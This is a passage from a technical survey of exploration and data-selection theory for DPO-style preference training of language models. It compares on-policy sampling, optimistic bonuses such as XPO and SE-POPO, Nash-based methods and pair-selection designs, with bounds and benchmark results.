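On-policy sampling still needs a large first batch when coverage is poor. That batch comes from the reference policy, so it must contain on the order of C labels. In the two-response example, only about two pairs in a first batch of 1,000 would contain both responses, and the resulting policy would be little better than a guess. Poor coverage adds to the labels that on-policy DPO needs at most once per round, whereas with fixed data it multiplies the number needed to make the estimate more accurate. Reducing the size of the first batch requires a different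 sampler, such as one with an exploration bonus or the optimal-design sampler that Kim and colleagues also propose.

The advantage therefore depends on how much accuracy a team needs. The shortfall in J equals β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to π\*, and Kim and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most the squared distance from θ\*. With β = 0.2, a parameter error of 0.1 lowers J by at most 0.002. If a shortfall of 0.1 is acceptable, a parameter error of about 0.7 is small enough, and by the formulas, either kind of data then requires about 20,000 labels.

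The comparison also leaves out the factor e^(4βR), which multiplies the on-policy bound. Since 2βR bounds the reward gaps, the factor reflects how strong preferences can be. Lowering β doesn't reduce it if the rewards stay the same, because R then rises. The factor is about 55 when βR = 1 and about 500 million when βR = 5, where the better response could win more than 99.99% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues call it a crude bound on the curvature of the Bradley–Terry model. They show that on-policy DPO keeps its advantage despite the factor if β is below 1/4 and ε is small compared with e^(−2βR).

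If λ is about 1/d, where d is the number of features, the on-policy bound grows as d² and the lower bound for fixed data grows as d. In the example with ε = 0.1, where the ratio of the two counts is about 26, the on-policy bound exceeds the lower bound once there are more than about 26 features, even without the other constants. On-policy data may well still be better, but the theorem no longer implies it.

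The factor 1/ε² in both counts comes from noise in the labels. Kim and colleagues also analyse on-policy training that uses a reward model's reward differences, which don't have this noise. The error then falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error.

### When to spend the labels

Using the same batch size in every round wastes labelled pairs. To shrink the distance by a given factor, a round's batch size must be proportional to C(r)/r². This ratio is large at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the estimate has to be precise. In between, a small batch is enough. In the two-response example, C(r)/r² is about 5.2 at the reference policy, falls to 0.6 at a distance of 2.4 and rises to 100 at a distance of 0.1.

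Kim and colleagues show how to exploit this when C(r) grows faster than r² at large distances. The first batch has on the order of C labels, later batches shrink geometrically, and a final batch on the order of R²/ε² labels achieves the required precision. The total is on the order of C + R²/ε² labels, or 12,500 in the main example, compared with 39,000 for equal batches. The number of rounds falls from order ln(R/ε) to order ln R, so it no longer depends on the final accuracy.

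In the two-response example, batches of 22,500, 22,500 and 90,000 reach an error of about 0.103. This is nearly as accurate as using three batches of 90,000 and takes half as many labels.

### Gradient steps and rounds

Shi and colleagues classify both offline and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling, which converges linearly. This is compatible with the result that gives on-policy data such a large advantage, because the two papers measure different kinds of progress.

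| | Shi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a separate score for each response | a weighted sum of features |
| Labels | unlimited, in the main theorems | a finite batch per round |
| Unit of progress | one gradient step | one new batch and a complete fit |
| Main limit on the rate | uneven curvature of the loss | batch size and coverage |

The two-response example shows why coverage matters much more when labels are limited. Under the reference policy, the informative pair has a very small weight, so its gradient is small. With exact gradients, a higher learning rate can make the policy improve as quickly as it would with a better sampler. But when the gradient is estimated from a finite batch, a higher learning rate also amplifies the noise. Reducing the error then requires more labels or a sampler that draws the informative pair more often.

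The classification also leaves out the base distribution, which coverage depends on. Here, offline DPO samples responses from the reference policy, and on-policy DPO samples them from the current policy.

More data also affects the two linear rates differently. With unlimited labels, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse would reach π\* in one round, even from the reference policy, provided its responses varied in every feature direction. Gradient descent with uniform sampling would still need many steps, because unlimited labels don't change the curvature. The number of rounds therefore gives little information about the total computation.

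The theorem about rounds doesn't apply to implementations like that of Guo and colleagues, which take one gradient step per batch and so never fit a batch completely. The theorems about exact gradients don't apply either, because each step uses a small, noisy sample of pairs.

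## Exploration: when sampling from the current policy misses good responses

On-policy sampling improves coverage from round to round only if the early rounds contain something to learn from. If the reference policy almost never produces a good response, the labeller never compares that response with anything, so DPO gets no training signal to make it more likely. The next batch misses it too. Exploration algorithms are meant to prevent this by steering the policy towards responses that nobody has judged yet.

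### A lower bound with two responses

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, showed how long the loop can last. Their example has one prompt and two responses, a common one with reward 1/2 and a rare one with reward 1. The reference policy produces the rare response with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)). For simplicity, the learner can choose only between π_ref and π\*.

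When β is small, π\* produces the rare response almost every time. Moving there gains 1/2 in reward and costs β log(1/ε), or 1/8, in KL penalty, so the objective J rises by about 3/8. Online DPO misses this gain in the following way:

1. The policy starts at π_ref, so both sampled responses are the common one with probability at least 1 − 2ε.
2. Such a pair compares a response with itself. Its implicit reward gap is zero under every policy, so π_ref and π\* have the same loss.
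3. The loss gives no reason to leave π_ref, and the next round begins from the same place.

The third step relies on the learner staying at π_ref when two policies fit equally well. Gradient descent would also stay there, because the gradient for an identical pair is zero. After 1/(2ε) rounds with one pair per round, there is a 37% chance that the rare response has never appeared.

The resulting theorem covers any β below about 0.087. For each such β, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8.

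| β | Reference probability of the rare response | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.00000000001 | 36 billion |

The expected wait for a given response depends only on ε, so lowering β doesn't make that response harder to find. The exponential appears because a weaker penalty makes rarer responses worth finding. A response whose reward is higher by Δ gets most of the probability under the optimal policy if its reference probability is above roughly e^(−Δ/β). This threshold depends only on Δ/β, so a reward gap of 5 with β = 0.1 can be as hard as a gap of 0.5 with β = 0.01.

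Offline and iterative DPO fail on the same example. Xie and colleagues point out that RLHF with PPO also fails in this way, even though it always trains on responses from the current policy.

### XPO: adding optimism to the DPO loss

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), changes both the sampler and the loss. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from π_ref.
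2. Label the pair and add it to all the earlier pairs.
3. Choose the policy that minimises

Σ_i (DPO loss on pair i) + α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i)

The second sum is smaller when the policy gives less probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy. That probability moves to other responses, so the policy starts producing ones it has rarely sampled. If these are bad, they lose their comparisons and the DPO loss lowers their probability again. The positive number α sets how much evidence is needed for that correction.

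In the two-response example, XPO escapes after one uninformative pair. Both policies have the same DPO loss, but π\* gives the common response a much lower probability, so XPO picks π\*. The next round almost certainly compares the rare response with the common one.

Reinforcement learning theorists use the term optimism in the face of uncertainty for this principle of acting on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that still fits the data. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derived a very similar method, VPO, directly from it. They start with a reward model and add a bonus for the highest value of J achievable under that model. This value is β log Z, where Z is the normalising constant of the optimal policy for those rewards.

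One difficulty is that preferences reveal only reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward would raise the bonus by 10 without changing any prediction. VPO therefore requires the average reward under a fixed *calibration policy* to be zero. As in the derivation of DPO, a reward r and its optimal policy π satisfy r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Taking π_ref as the calibration policy and averaging over its responses removes r, which leaves

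β log Z = β KL(π_ref‖π)

The bonus is therefore the improvement over the reference policy that the policy's implicit rewards predict. In the three-response example from earlier sections, it equals 0.27 at π\*, the difference between the optimal J of 0.77 and the reference policy's 0.50. XPO's extra term estimates the same divergence from samples, apart from a constant. The KL penalty in J uses the two policies in the opposite order, so the bonus does not simply cancel it.

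VPO draws both responses from the current policy. For fixed datasets it reverses the sign of the bonus, which makes the policy pessimistic about responses that the data don't cover.

### What XPO guarantees

Suppose the policy class contains π\*, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and implicit rewards never exceed V_max in size. Xie and colleagues prove that after T labels, the best policy XPO has produced has a shortfall in J of at most about

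(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log|Π| / T)

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors. There is no term exponential in 1/β, so XPO avoids the long wait in the example.

C_cov is the *coverability* of the policy class. It is the largest ratio of any policy's probability for a response to the sampling distribution's, when we use the single sampling distribution that best covers every policy in the class. The ordinary coverage coefficient uses π_ref as the sampling distribution instead. In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2, because sampling each response half the time covers every policy, while the coefficient for π_ref is about e^(1/(8β)).

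Coverability can still be enormous. If the class contained every possible policy, C_cov would equal the number of possible responses. The theorem is useful only if the policies in the class are related, so that a few comparisons rule out many of them.

The proof depends on the choice of sampler. If XPO drew both responses from the current policy, and that policy moved entirely to an untested response, XPO would compare the response only with itself and never learn whether it was good. XPO avoids this by drawing the second response from a fixed policy. Xie and colleagues show that any other fixed policy would also work, as would a uniform mixture of past policies.

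They also note that the original guarantee for VPO covered only rewards linear in known features and was exponential in the KL parameter.

XPO needs little more computation per step than DPO, since the loss already requires the log-probability of each ỹ. But the optimism term makes the objective non-convex, even for log-linear policies, and the theorem assumes that every round finds the global minimum over all the data so far. Xie and colleagues expect finding this minimum to become harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration is most useful.

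### A second policy that looks for uncertainty

GSHF, the iterative method by Xiong and colleagues, explores by changing how it samples responses, rather than by changing the loss. As Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, a main policy exploits the current reward estimate and supplies the first response. The second comes from an "enhancer" policy, chosen to maximise the uncertainty about how its responses compare with the main policy's.

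When rewards are linear in known features, this uncertainty has a standard formula. Let ψ be the difference between two responses' feature vectors. Its uncertainty is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + Σ_s ψ_s ψ_sᵀ

The sum runs over past pairs, and λ is a small positive number that keeps V invertible. With λ = 1, a direction of length 1 that 99 earlier pairs have tested has an uncertainty of 0.1, compared with 1 for an untested one. In the two-response example, the enhancer would choose the rare response immediately.

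GSHF needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to bring the shortfall in J below ε. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that maximising uncertainty over all policies is intractable for a language model, and that experiments with this kind of method usually test heuristic variants. Pairing the current policy with the reference policy, or the best of several samples with the worst, takes little compute, but the guarantee doesn't cover these pairings.

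### When one response nearly always wins

XPO's guarantee contains the factor e^(2R_max), so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy scales with e^(4R_max), which is about 500 million when R_max is 5. Large reward ranges are common, because any question with one correct answer has responses that win almost every comparison. Xie and colleagues considered the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model but left open whether some algorithm could avoid it.

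Chen and colleagues traced the factor to how the second response in each pair is chosen. Suppose the current policy writes a response with reward 9, and the best response has reward 10. If the sampler takes the second response from a reference policy that writes responses with reward 0, the current response wins 99.988% of its comparisons and the best one wins 99.995%. Telling these rates apart by two standard errors takes about 110,000 comparisons for each response. If the labeller compared the two good responses directly, about 15 comparisons would be enough, because the better one would win 73% of the time.

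XPO's theoretical sampler always includes a response from π_ref, so it has this problem once the policy has improved a lot. SE-POPO, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, makes two changes.

The first is to the bonus. Within each stage of training, a subroutine called POPO adds to the DPO objective

α × average of σ(h(y, y′)), with y from the trained policy π and y′ from a sampler π_sam

where h is the implicit reward gap. This is the win rate that the policy predicts for itself against the sampler. It can't exceed 1, whereas the bonus in XPO and VPO grows with the size of the imagined rewards.

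The second change is to replace the opponent from time to time. SE-POPO keeps π_sam fixed for a stage, then uses the policy that comes out of that stage as the sampler for the next. A lemma explains why this helps. If a response y beats the sampler's response y′ by no more than 1 in reward, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [ P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ]

where y\* is the best response. An error in win rates then becomes an error in reward with a factor proportional to R_max instead of exponential in it. If y does beat y′ by more than 1, the lemma doesn't apply, but the next sampler will be much stronger. Since the whole range of rewards is R_max, such large improvements can happen only about R_max times.

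The number of labels is therefore polynomial in the reward range, which settles the question Xie and colleagues left open. The result concerns the average reward without the KL penalty, so it isn't directly comparable with XPO's bound on J.

### Greedy sampling and the lower bound

A result by Wu and colleagues seems to contradict all of this. Their algorithm uses no bonus or enhancer. It fits a reward model to the data so far, computes the optimal policy for that model, and draws one response from that policy and one from π_ref. They prove that its *regret*, the sum of its shortfalls in J over all T rounds, grows only in proportion to log T. The average shortfall therefore falls roughly as 1/T, faster than XPO's 1/√T.

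The constant explains how both results can be true. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the regret is

(4/β) e^(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and d measures how often new comparisons can surprise the learner. The part that depends on β grows extremely fast:

| β | (4/β) e^(2/β + 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
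| 1/3 | 13,000 |
| 0.1 | 50 billion |
| 0.01 | about 10⁹⁰ |

At β = 0.01, the lower bound for online DPO implies a regret of at least 17,000 over the first 134,000 rounds, which is well below this limit. The logarithmic growth may only become apparent over an exponentially long run.

The proof also shows that greedy sampling gets its exploration from the reference policy, π_ref. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't make any response more than e^(1/β) times as probable as π_ref does, so any response that matters to the optimum will eventually appear in samples from π_ref. When β is 1, the ratio is at most 2.7, and sampling from π_ref explores well enough. When β is 0.01, the ratio can reach 10⁴³, so responses that matter may be too rare under π_ref to be sampled in practice.

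Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential constant is necessary. The two-response example implies that some exponential factor is necessary. Until the rare response appears, a reward model that scores both responses equally fits the data as well as the true one. If the algorithm picks that model, its policy stays at π_ref, so greedy sampling and online DPO draw the same pairs. The exponent could be much smaller than 2/β, since the example only requires an exponent of 1/(8β).

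Which method has the better guarantee therefore depends on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, coverability is 2, and the remaining factors are ignored, greedy sampling needs about e^(2/β)/ε labels to reach a shortfall of ε, and XPO needs about 110/ε². At β = 1, greedy sampling needs fewer labels for any ε below 1, but at β = 0.1, XPO needs fewer unless ε is below about 0.0000002.

In simulations with six responses, Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods at β = 1. The methods converged at similar rates, though greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and 1/3. The lower bound does not apply in any of these settings.

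### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The bonuses in XPO and POPO don't account for which comparisons the labeller has already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add this information to POPO's bonus. Their method, DEPO, replaces σ(h) with σ(h + b), where b is proportional to the uncertainty √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) of the pair. A response can then keep a high predicted win rate after a few early losses, as long as the data contain little information about similar responses.

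To apply this to a language model, the algorithm averages a frozen model's hidden states over each response and projects the result to 512 numbers. It uses a standard formula to update V⁻¹ after each pair, so it never has to invert V from scratch.

The theory is less of an advance than it looks. The regret bound, which counts lost win rate instead of lost reward, again contains a factor exponential in the reward range. Its data-dependent part is proportional to √(dT/γ), where d is now the number of features and γ is the smallest variation among the sampled pairs in any feature direction. Without an assumption about γ, the corresponding term is d√T. But the feature differences have length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d, which means √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

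The practical version also differs from the theory. To avoid sampling from the policy during optimisation, it applies the bonus to stored responses from the sampler. The published objective rewards making these responses more likely, whereas XPO's term rewards making them less likely. The uncertainty b strengthens this push only for responses whose implicit reward is below −b/2, which are already less likely under the policy than under the reference policy. For a response with an implicit reward of −4, raising b from 0 to 2 makes the push about six times stronger. With the default settings, however, b is only about 0.02 for a typical past pair, which changes the push by at most 2%.

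### Experiments with exploration bonuses

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three large rounds. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates in chat, against 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2% against 24.9%. They warn that separate runs can differ by three or four points, so these gains could be noise. The runs also departed from the algorithm in the theorem, since both responses came from the current policy and α was zero in the last round.

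Zhang and colleagues compared four methods that all used on-policy pairs, starting from the same model and training for three rounds. The held-out prompts in the table come from the training distribution, and the preference model that labelled the training pairs also judged the responses to these prompts. The coding results come from a separate experiment with a different model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Held-out prompts | GSM8K (maths) | Easy coding problems |
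|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 57.6 |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 78.4 ± 0.5 | 58.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 58.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 62.5 |

Before training, the model scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO without a bonus therefore accounts for 26 of the 31 points that DEPO gained. Compared with the ranges, the differences are large on AlpacaEval 2 but small on held-out prompts and mathematics. It is unclear why DEPO beats POPO, given how little b changes the training signal.

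Zhang and colleagues also ran DEPO with a sampler that paired a response from the previous round's policy with one from the reference policy. The final win rate on AlpacaEval prompts fell only from 92.5% to 91.7%, but the average reward fell from 0.21 to −2.63. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that a weak opponent makes comparisons uninformative, although the first response was also one round out of date.

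These benchmarks measure general improvement, and ordinary sampling already produces many responses worth comparing. None of the experiments directly tests the lower bound, which would require setting up a task with a valuable response that the reference policy almost never generates and measuring how long each method takes to find it.

### Exploration when preferences have no reward

If preferences form a cycle, no reward function describes them, so optimism about rewards makes no sense. An alternative goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat on average when the KL penalties of both are included. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) approaches it by repeatedly training the policy on comparisons between its own responses.

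INPO has the same exploration problem as online DPO. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* where INPO makes no real progress until the number of pairs reaches the order of e^(1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, there is a 90% probability that INPO needs at least 1.8 billion pairs in this case.

Exploration is harder here because the policy must hold up against every possible opponent, including ones that never appeared in training. Their algorithm, ENPO, therefore trains an explorer to provide opponents. In each round it does the following:

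1. It pairs responses from an earlier policy with responses from the explorer, and estimates how often each response so far beats the current policy.
2. It fits a new policy to these win rates, with an extra term that favours the current policy's own recent responses. This term has the opposite sign to XPO's and stops the policy from moving too far in one round.
3. It chooses a new explorer whose responses expose the largest disagreement between the new policy and some alternative, relative to how well past pairs have already tested that disagreement.

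ENPO's regret grows roughly as √T, and a variant called BENPO reduces this growth to log T. Neither bound has the factor exponential in 1/β that remains in the greedy bounds. But BENPO has to solve a full two-player game in every round, which is impractical for a language model.

ENPO needs many labels. In round t, it estimates win rates for about t² responses using t comparisons each, so round 100 requires about a million labels. DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that needs little compute, and it takes only a few gradient steps per round.

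Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO and DENPO at several step sizes, and also lowered β for the two largest. After three rounds, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

| Step size relative to default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 |
| 2 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 |
| 4 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 |
| 8 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

The untrained model scored 28.6% and XPO 40.8%, though XPO was tested at only one setting. DENPO did slightly worse than INPO at the default step size but better at larger ones, where INPO eventually fell below the untrained model. The stabilising term in ENPO's second step could produce this pattern on its own, and these runs changed that term and the explorer at the same time.

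## Choosing which pairs of responses to label

The theory seems to conflict on which two of several responses to a prompt a team should compare. The mixed sampler of Shi and colleagues favours pairs with a large reward gap, whereas classical experimental design favours pairs whose winner is hard to predict, because each label on such a pair provides more information.

### Even curvature or informative labels

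If the true reward gap between two responses is g, a labeller prefers the better one with probability σ(g), so the variance of a single label is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which equals σ′(g). This preference variance is also the label's Fisher information, a measure of how much we learn about g from one label. After n labels on the pair, the estimate of g has a variance of about 1/(nσ′(g)). Since σ′ is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.018 at a gap of 4, estimating a gap of 4 as precisely as a gap of 0 takes about 14 times as many labels.

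The mixed sampler weights pairs by 1/σ′, which gives the most weight to the pairs with the least informative labels. This does no harm when gradients are exact, because there is no label noise, and the extra weight evens out the curvature of the loss. But when labels are noisy and limited in number, the sampler uses many of them on comparisons with a predictable winner.

Suppose a team has n labels to measure two unrelated and equally important reward gaps, one of 0 and one of 4. Weighting the pairs by 1/σ′ puts 93% of the labels on the larger gap, and the two squared errors add up to about 121/n. An even split gives the same total. The best split weights the pairs by 1/√σ′, which puts 79% of the labels on the larger gap and lowers the total to 91/n.

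In practice, reward gaps are related because responses share features, and responses with very different rewards usually have different features. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by an unknown slope whose true value is 1. A label on a pair with gap x then carries information x²σ′(x) about the slope.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information about the gap | Information about the slope |
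|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The most informative pair here has a gap of about 2.4. Pairs with much smaller gaps are too similar to provide much information about the slope, and those with much larger gaps have a nearly certain winner. *Active Reward Modeling* (2025) likewise recommends choosing pairs with moderate reward differences, while also exploring the model's feature space.

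### PILAF and the true objective

PILAF's authors, Feng and colleagues, recommend comparing responses of similar quality that have very different gradients. Yet their own sampler draws pairs in proportion to 1/σ′, because they derived it from the gradient of the RLHF objective J:

∇J(π_θ) = (1/2β) × average of δ(y, y′) [∇u(y) − ∇u(y′)]

Here both responses come from the current policy, u is the implicit reward, and δ is the reward-gap error. Suppose the sampler draws each pair with probability proportional to π_θ(y)π_θ(y′)/σ′(h), where h is the implicit reward gap. Then the slope σ′ cancels, as it does for the mixed sampler, and the DPO gradient points along ∇J.

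PILAF achieves this with its mixture of on-policy and tilted pairs. The exact version also gives each prompt its own weight in the loss, which the practical version omits. The alignment with J is only approximate, and the possible discrepancy grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, as with the similar bound described earlier.

Feng and colleagues also describe the sampler as statistically optimal. They prove that the estimated parameters are most precise in the directions where J is most sensitive. However, the last step of the proof replaces responses from the current policy with responses from π\*, which is accurate only when the two policies are close. The theorem also doesn't rule out another sampler that needs fewer labels.

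The table uses the three-response example as a check. It shows how many labels are needed to bring the expected shortfall in J down to 0.01, based on the standard large-sample approximation and the assumption that the policy has reached π\*.

| Sampler | A and B | A and C | B and C | Same response twice | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 21% | 19% | 26% | 34% | 306 |
| PILAF, exact version | 19% | 33% | 24% | 24% | 278 |
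| On-policy, identical pairs discarded | 32% | 29% | 39% | 0 | 203 |
| PILAF, identical pairs discarded | 25% | 43% | 31% | 0 | 211 |
| Best possible | 35% | 26% | 39% | 0 | 202 |

PILAF needs 9% fewer labels than on-policy sampling because it produces fewer identical pairs. If the team discards identical pairs before labelling, PILAF needs 4% more labels than on-policy sampling. With a language model, uninformative pairs are harder to filter out, so PILAF's tilt may still help. This could partly explain why PILAF needed about 40% fewer labels in the iterative experiment described earlier.

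PILAF can't improve the first round of training. The policy still equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the tilted policies are the same as the current one.

### Choosing from a larger pool

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address that first round. Generating a response costs much less than having a person compare two, so they generate many responses per prompt from the reference policy and label only some of the possible pairs (eight responses give 28 pairs). A *design* is a probability distribution over all the pairs in the pool, and they draw the n pairs to label from this distribution.

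To compare designs, Han and colleagues use the quantity

tr( I Σ_D⁻¹ )

The matrix I measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the probabilities of the responses that π\* produces. Σ_D is the average of ggᵀ over pairs from the design D, where g is the gradient of a pair's implicit reward gap, so it measures how strongly each direction affects those gaps. If some directions have no effect on any pair's gap, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. The trace is large when a direction strongly affects the final policy but has little effect on the gaps of the pairs in the design.

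They prove that, with enough labels, DPO's shortfall in J is at most a constant times this trace divided by n. They also prove that no method that learns from the same design can have an expected shortfall, averaged over a prior distribution for the true parameters, below β/(2n) times the average trace. Apart from constants, the trace therefore determines how useful a design is.

Σ_D leaves out the factor σ′, so the criterion treats labels as equally informative whether the two responses are evenly matched or one is strongly preferred. This matters little when preferences are mild. In the three-response example, the design that minimises the trace needs less than 1% more labels than the best possible design. With reward gaps of up to 4, the information in a label varies 14-fold, and the bounds account for this variation through their constants.

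The best design depends on the optimal policy π\*, which is unknown before training. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead and prove that the resulting design is nearly optimal if the two policies' parameters are close enough.

In their simulations, this substitute did almost as well as the design based on π\*. Sampling pairs uniformly needed more labels. Sampling responses from the reference policy did worst, and in the tabular simulation it barely improved with more labels, because the very uneven reference policy kept producing the same few responses.

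Another simulation, with 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, compared the trace design with two other selection methods. One was Dope, which aims to rank responses accurately and comes from *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues. The other was a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. The trace design's shortfall in J was 4–44% lower than Dope's and 58–61% lower than that of the one-batch ActiveDPO.

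The language-model tests are less demanding. With GPT-2 Large and a budget of 175 labels, the trace design improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence on film reviews, both when used to choose prompts and when used to choose two of eight responses to each prompt. With Pythia-2.8B, Han and colleagues used the design to select 50% or 60% of the 160,800 existing pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset, and the resulting policies had higher win rates at all three sampling temperatures tested. Both tests compared the design only with an arbitrary selection of pairs, so they don't show whether it beats a simple rule such as avoiding near-duplicates.

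### A design for the worst case

Kim and colleagues use a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty about any response. Their procedure for log-linear policies with d features has three steps:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest value of (φ(y) − φ̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ(y) − φ̄). Here φ(y) is the response's feature vector, and φ̄ and V are the mean and covariance of the features under that distribution. The smallest achievable value is exactly d.
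2. Subtract each prompt's φ̄ from its responses' features and compute a second design over all combinations of prompt and response. Keep only its distribution over prompts, which says how often to use each one.
3. Run two rounds of DPO, sampling from an equal mixture of this combined design and the current policy.

The design half of the mixture keeps the first estimate from being badly wrong in any direction, so the resulting policy covers π\* well. The on-policy half of the second batch then concentrates on the responses that matter most.

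Two batches on the order of dR²/ε² labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a target error of ε, measured over responses from π\*. This result holds when β is about 1/R, where R bounds the length of the optimal parameter vector, and ε is small compared with 1/d. Unlike the guarantee for purely on-policy DPO, it doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers π\*.

In the earlier coverage example, only 0.2% of the reference policy's pairs contained both responses. A G-optimal design gives each response a probability of one half, and mixing it equally with the reference policy raises the share of these informative pairs to at least 25%. Estimating the parameter to within about 0.1 then takes at most about 180,000 labels in a single round, compared with 22.5 million from the reference policy alone.

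The team can compute the design before training and never needs to update it, whereas GSHF needs at least on the order of d rounds and a new exploration policy for each. However, the first step requires a separate design for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could avoid this. Each design also has to range over every possible response, which is impossible for a language model. A team could restrict it to a pool of sampled responses, but the design would then never include good responses from outside the pool.

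### Choosing the largest error

Huang and colleagues choose pairs by how much the policy still has to learn about them. In their analysis of single-pair updates, described earlier, always choosing the pair with the largest reward-gap error takes less than half as many steps as uniform sampling.

At the start of training every implicit gap is zero, so the pair with the largest error is the one with the largest reward gap. This choice agrees with the mixed sampler. The analysis again assumes exact preference probabilities, and with single noisy labels the same rule could use the labelling budget on pairs with an obvious winner.

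In practice a reward model has to estimate the true gap, and the largest apparent errors are often its own mistakes. In one case the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The apparent error was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. Huang and colleagues therefore rank pairs by

M_AP = |reward gap| − |implicit reward gap|

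which is only 0.7 for this pair, below the average of about 1.3. This rule also gives low scores to pairs on which the policy really is confidently wrong, so it departs from the theorem exactly where the true error is largest.

They tested M_AP by selecting the best 40% of an existing dataset, about 24,000 pairs. The main runs used SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and divides log-probabilities by response length. Compared with random selection, M_AP raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points for two models. These win rates adjust for the judge's preference for long answers.

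Another experiment with DPO started with 10,000 pairs and added 10,000 more. Some of the added pairs used new prompts from the same source, UltraFeedback. Others used prompts rewritten by a language model, and Huang and colleagues selected from these by reward gap or by M_AP. The length-controlled win rates were as follows.

| Added pairs | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 54.0% |
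| New prompts, no selection | 42.7% | 62.6% |
| Rewritten prompts, largest reward gap | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Rewritten prompts, largest M_AP | 42.8% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having more data. M_AP beat selection by reward gap by 2.9 points on Llama and 0.6 on Gemma, which gives the theory some support. These runs compare final policies, so they don't test the prediction that the number of steps halves.

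### Best against worst, and the pairs in between

Many teams sample several responses, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this method can train a worse model as the number of samples grows. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

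To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven, which were the best, the worst, and those with rewards closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven make 21 possible pairings. They trained a separate policy on each pairing for each of four models, or 84 policies in all. Every policy beat the model it started from. In most cases, the best pairing was the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one two standard deviations below.

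They repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8% before training. In the table, s is the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt.

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: mean + 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Mean − 2s | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Mean − s | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Mean + s | 42.3% | 35.2% |
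| Mean + 2s | 28.4% | – |

The poor results for small gaps fit the theory, since similar responses provide little to learn from. The drop for the worst response also seems to fit, since the theory predicts that very uneven pairs are uninformative too. But label noise can't explain this drop, because the reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred.

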